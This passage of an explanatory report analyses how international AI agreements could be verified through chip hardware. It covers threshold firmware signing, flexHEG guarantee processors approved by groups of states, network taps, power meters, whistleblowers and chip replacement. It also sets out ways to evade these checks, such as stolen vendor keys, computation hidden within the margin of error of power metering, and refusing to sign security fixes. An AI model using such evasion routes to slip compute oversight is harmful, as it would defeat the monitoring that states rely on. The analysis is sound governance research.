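Suppose a signing key is split among five holders, a thief needs three parts to use it, and each holder has an independent 5% chance a year of having their part stolen. The chance that three particular holders lose their parts and the other two don't is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.0113%. There are ten possible groups of three, so the chance that exactly three holders lose their parts is about 0.113%. Adding the much smaller chances that four or all five do brings the yearly risk to about 0.12%, compared with 5% if a single holder had the whole key.

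That figure assumes that a thief has to collect all three parts within a year. If the parts never change, a thief can collect them one at a time over many years. Over ten years, each holder has a 40% chance of losing a part, and the chance that at least three do is 32%.

The holders can prevent this by regularly replacing their parts without changing the key. In the toy example, the first holder adds 11 to 20 and the second subtracts 11 from 23. The new parts, 31 and 12, still add up to 43, but a thief who stole the old 20 can't combine it with the new 12 to get the key. If the five holders did this every year, the ten-year risk would be about 1.2%.

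Real holders are unlikely to fail independently. If all five use the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every part. A 1% yearly chance of such an event would raise the total risk almost tenfold, to about 1.1%, and recruiting more holders with the same module would not help. If three of the five were American companies, one secret order from Washington might also be enough to get a signature. The holders would therefore need to use different equipment and be subject to different governments.

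Three holders could also block a release by refusing to sign, responding too slowly or losing their parts, since only two holders would be left to sign. The table shows how the choice of threshold trades one risk against the other, assuming each holder has a 10% chance of failing to sign an urgent fix in time.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Yearly chance that a thief gets enough parts | Refusals that block a fix | Chance that an urgent fix fails |
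|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 41% |

Key holders who sign whatever the vendor sends them protect against theft, but not against a backdoor the vendor put in the release. To guard against a backdoor, they would have to review each release before signing, which would delay fixes for flaws that attackers are already using.

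### Transferring the power to sign

An owner can also take part in approving firmware. Caliptra, an open-source design for the security block that starts a data-centre chip, requires the vendor's signature on its firmware and can also require the owner's. Requiring both signatures protects an owner from a thief or a foreign government that has the vendor's key and wants to install spyware.

Requiring the owner's signature as well as the vendor's does little for a verifier, because an owner who wants to remove a limit will add that signature to firmware signed with a stolen vendor key, so the verifier needs a signature of its own.

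| Who must sign | Could a thief with the vendor's key unlock a willing owner's chips? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | Yes | One theft is enough |
| Vendor and owner | Yes, because the owner would sign too | The verifier has no say |
| Verifier alone | No | The verifier's key becomes the one to steal |
| Vendor and verifier | No | Either can block a repair |

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who does not trust the vendor may be able to take over the power to approve firmware if the vendor's key is revoked. Whether this would work on chips already sold depends on their fuses. If a chip has an empty key slot, firmware signed by the vendor could burn in the fingerprint of the verifier's public key and then cancel the vendor's slots. If the factory filled every slot, the vendor could only hand over one of its spare private keys, and it could not prove that it had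 kept no copy. Nvidia does not seem to have said publicly whether the H100 has an empty slot.

If a verifier held the only valid key, it could refuse to sign urgent firmware fixes for a rival's chips, and it would still need the vendor to write those fixes. Requiring signatures from both the vendor and the verifier would stop either from changing the firmware alone, but the chip would have to be able to check two signatures.

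Baker and colleagues also describe offline licensing, which would let a verifier see every licence but not refuse one. The country under inspection would issue its own licences, but only from a small, known set of chips, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. Spare licensing chips in secure storage would protect the country if somebody sabotaged the first set. A foreign government could not shut down the country's chips by withholding licences, so the verifier would have to respond to a suspicious licence by other means.

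Parties other than the vendor could also produce the reference values for approved firmware. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier and the inspected country create them together by simulating a compliant start-up inside a protected computing environment that keeps private code secret. They warn that such environments are secure only if the verifier has other reasons to trust the underlying equipment. Running the simulation on the same vendor's chips would make verification depend on that vendor again.

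### Rules approved by a group of states

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would move rule-checking out of the AI chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, which later papers call the guarantee processor. All information entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. This processor would be open source, and owners could compile its updates themselves.

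*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a guarantee processor that would accept an update only with signatures from a set number of authorized parties. Someone with the AI chip vendor's stolen firmware key could still alter the AI chip, but could not use that key to change the guarantee processor's rules. The paper leaves open who the authorized parties would be, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states.

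The fullest account of how states might share the power to sign rule changes is *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). It proposes that every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign each change. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, but a majority of approvers could extend the current one.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China, the European Union and a bloc of smaller states. If China refuses to sign a new rule, the rule fails. But the other three can extend the existing rules for another three months, so China can't shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. Because every approver must sign a new rule, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be.

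A refusal to sign could also be part of an attack. The same paper considers a state that secretly finds a flaw in the guarantee processor, uses it to escape the rules, and then refuses to sign the repair, leaving everyone else bound. The paper therefore suggests that an agreement would probably be more stable if it relied on verification alone, with chips reporting what they do but not enforcing rules. If one side were caught cheating, the other could stop complying at once, without having to break the locks on its own chips.

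Owners might fear that the approvers would impose ever stricter rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest a fallback, a minimal set of rules that any chip could always return to, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. But Petrie and Aarne note that nobody could repair a security flaw in the fallback version without the owner's cooperation.

The parties would still have to trust whoever makes the guarantee processor. Because the processor is small and does not need to be fast, its designers could publish the full design, and inspectors could take random samples apart and check them against it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and use the majority result when their outputs differ. Petrie and Aarne warn that this might make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

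Owners could add some versions to chips they already have. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, which carries data between servers, the most promising part for outsiders to modify. Amazon already replaces the standard network cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks with its own. A replacement card would have access to the traffic between servers and might read the GPU's memory directly, but it would be easier to disconnect than a processor built into the chip. An enclosure that reveals tampering would reduce that risk.

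Nobody has yet demonstrated a version secure enough for rival states. Petrie and colleagues described work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts, costing under $5,000 a unit, but it was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne thought in 2025 that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million for a working version. Their estimates for the enclosure, the processor and the software that records a chip's work total 38 to 78 person-years, not counting the work of combining and installing the parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic estimate of the time needed, under two years for a team to design and test one retrofitted version.

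### Evidence from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others. Only the first relies on the AI chip to report on itself.

| Layer | Could it cover chips already sold? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Only if the existing features are secure enough | Suppliers that the verifier may not trust |
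| Network taps | Partly | Some links are out of reach |
| Power meters and other sensors | Yes | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | A cheater can use a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

**Network taps** would record a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and the verifier would check whether the sample matched the work the owner had declared. Some of the fastest links are inside proprietary equipment, so covering them would mean redesigning hardware next to the chip. The verifier would also learn little from encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the key.

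**Power meters and other sensors** would help account for all the computation at a site. The verifier would first re-run random segments of the declared work on trusted computers to check that the results were genuine, then check whether that work explained the site's electricity use. If the chips were also doing secret work, the declared tasks would appear to run too slowly or use too much power.

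A cheater can hide computation within the method's margin of error. On a site with 10,000 H100s, a 10% margin could conceal the work of 1,000 chips, which would take about 11 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. On a site with 100,000 H100s, the same margin would conceal the work of 10,000 chips, which could reach the threshold in 33 days. Measuring each chip separately would narrow the margin but require millions of sensors worldwide.

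Taps and sensors may also contain firmware protected by someone's key. But unlike the AI chips, they can be simple devices that both sides design and inspect together. Baker and colleagues also want the owner to limit what these devices can transmit, often by keeping them off the internet, which would make them harder to use for spying or sabotage.

Physical inspections could begin immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because inspectors need only enough access to count the chips and install cameras. The report also favours limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, enough to answer users' questions but not to join a large training run. Inspectors could check such a limit without seeing any code, and if it depended on missing cables,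 they could confirm it by looking. A limit set in a network switch would require them to rely on the switch maker's firmware.

Slow links are a weaker barrier if developers learn to train models across poorly connected sites. Both this report and Baker and colleagues describe this as a growing problem.

**Whistleblower programmes** work best when cheating takes many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. With 20 carefully chosen people, the chance would be 18%. A state could lower these chances by watching or threatening its staff, so Baker and colleagues recommend regular face-to-face meetings between employees and verifiers, along with rewards and a way to report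 anonymously. As AI systems take over more engineering work, fewer people may know enough to report a violation.

Verifiers could also interview staff and look for contradictions in their answers. Baker and colleagues think better lie detection could make interviews more reliable, but they advise against developing it because governments could abuse it.

**National intelligence agencies** don't need the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from such agencies. A small country without a strong intelligence service might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

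These sources can support one another. Somebody who uses a stolen key to get past the on-chip layer still needs people to install the firmware and electricity to run the chips. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers, on and off the chip, until researchers solve a long list of open problems. Methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be against a determined state.

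### Replacing the chips

If the security features of existing chips proved too weak, owners could replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is only a rough guide, because the 4 million is an estimate of all the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, most of which were not H100s, and the number of installed chips has grown greatly since then. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100s' worth of computing power in January 2026. Replacing that at $30,000 per H100 would cost over $450 billion, although newer chips provide the same power for less money.

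Manufacturers would also need time to make the replacements, and owners would lose computing power if they had to switch off the old chips first. Unless the agreement provided for destroying the old chips or keeping them under inspection, owners could move them to undeclared sites.

New chips would also need a better design. Baker and colleagues recommend a dedicated security section that outside experts have tested and anyone can examine. A verifier who distrusted the manufacturer could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, photograph the circuits under a microscope and compare them with the published design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but laboratories could save time by working on a different layer of each sample, or by examining only the security section. Before the factory burned the fuses, the parties would also have to agree on whose keys the new chips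 would trust.

An agreement could reduce the cost by requiring new chips only in the largest training clusters. Re-equipping a 100,000-chip cluster would cost about $3 billion. Owners could keep their older chips for other work, in small groups with slow outside links that inspectors could check.
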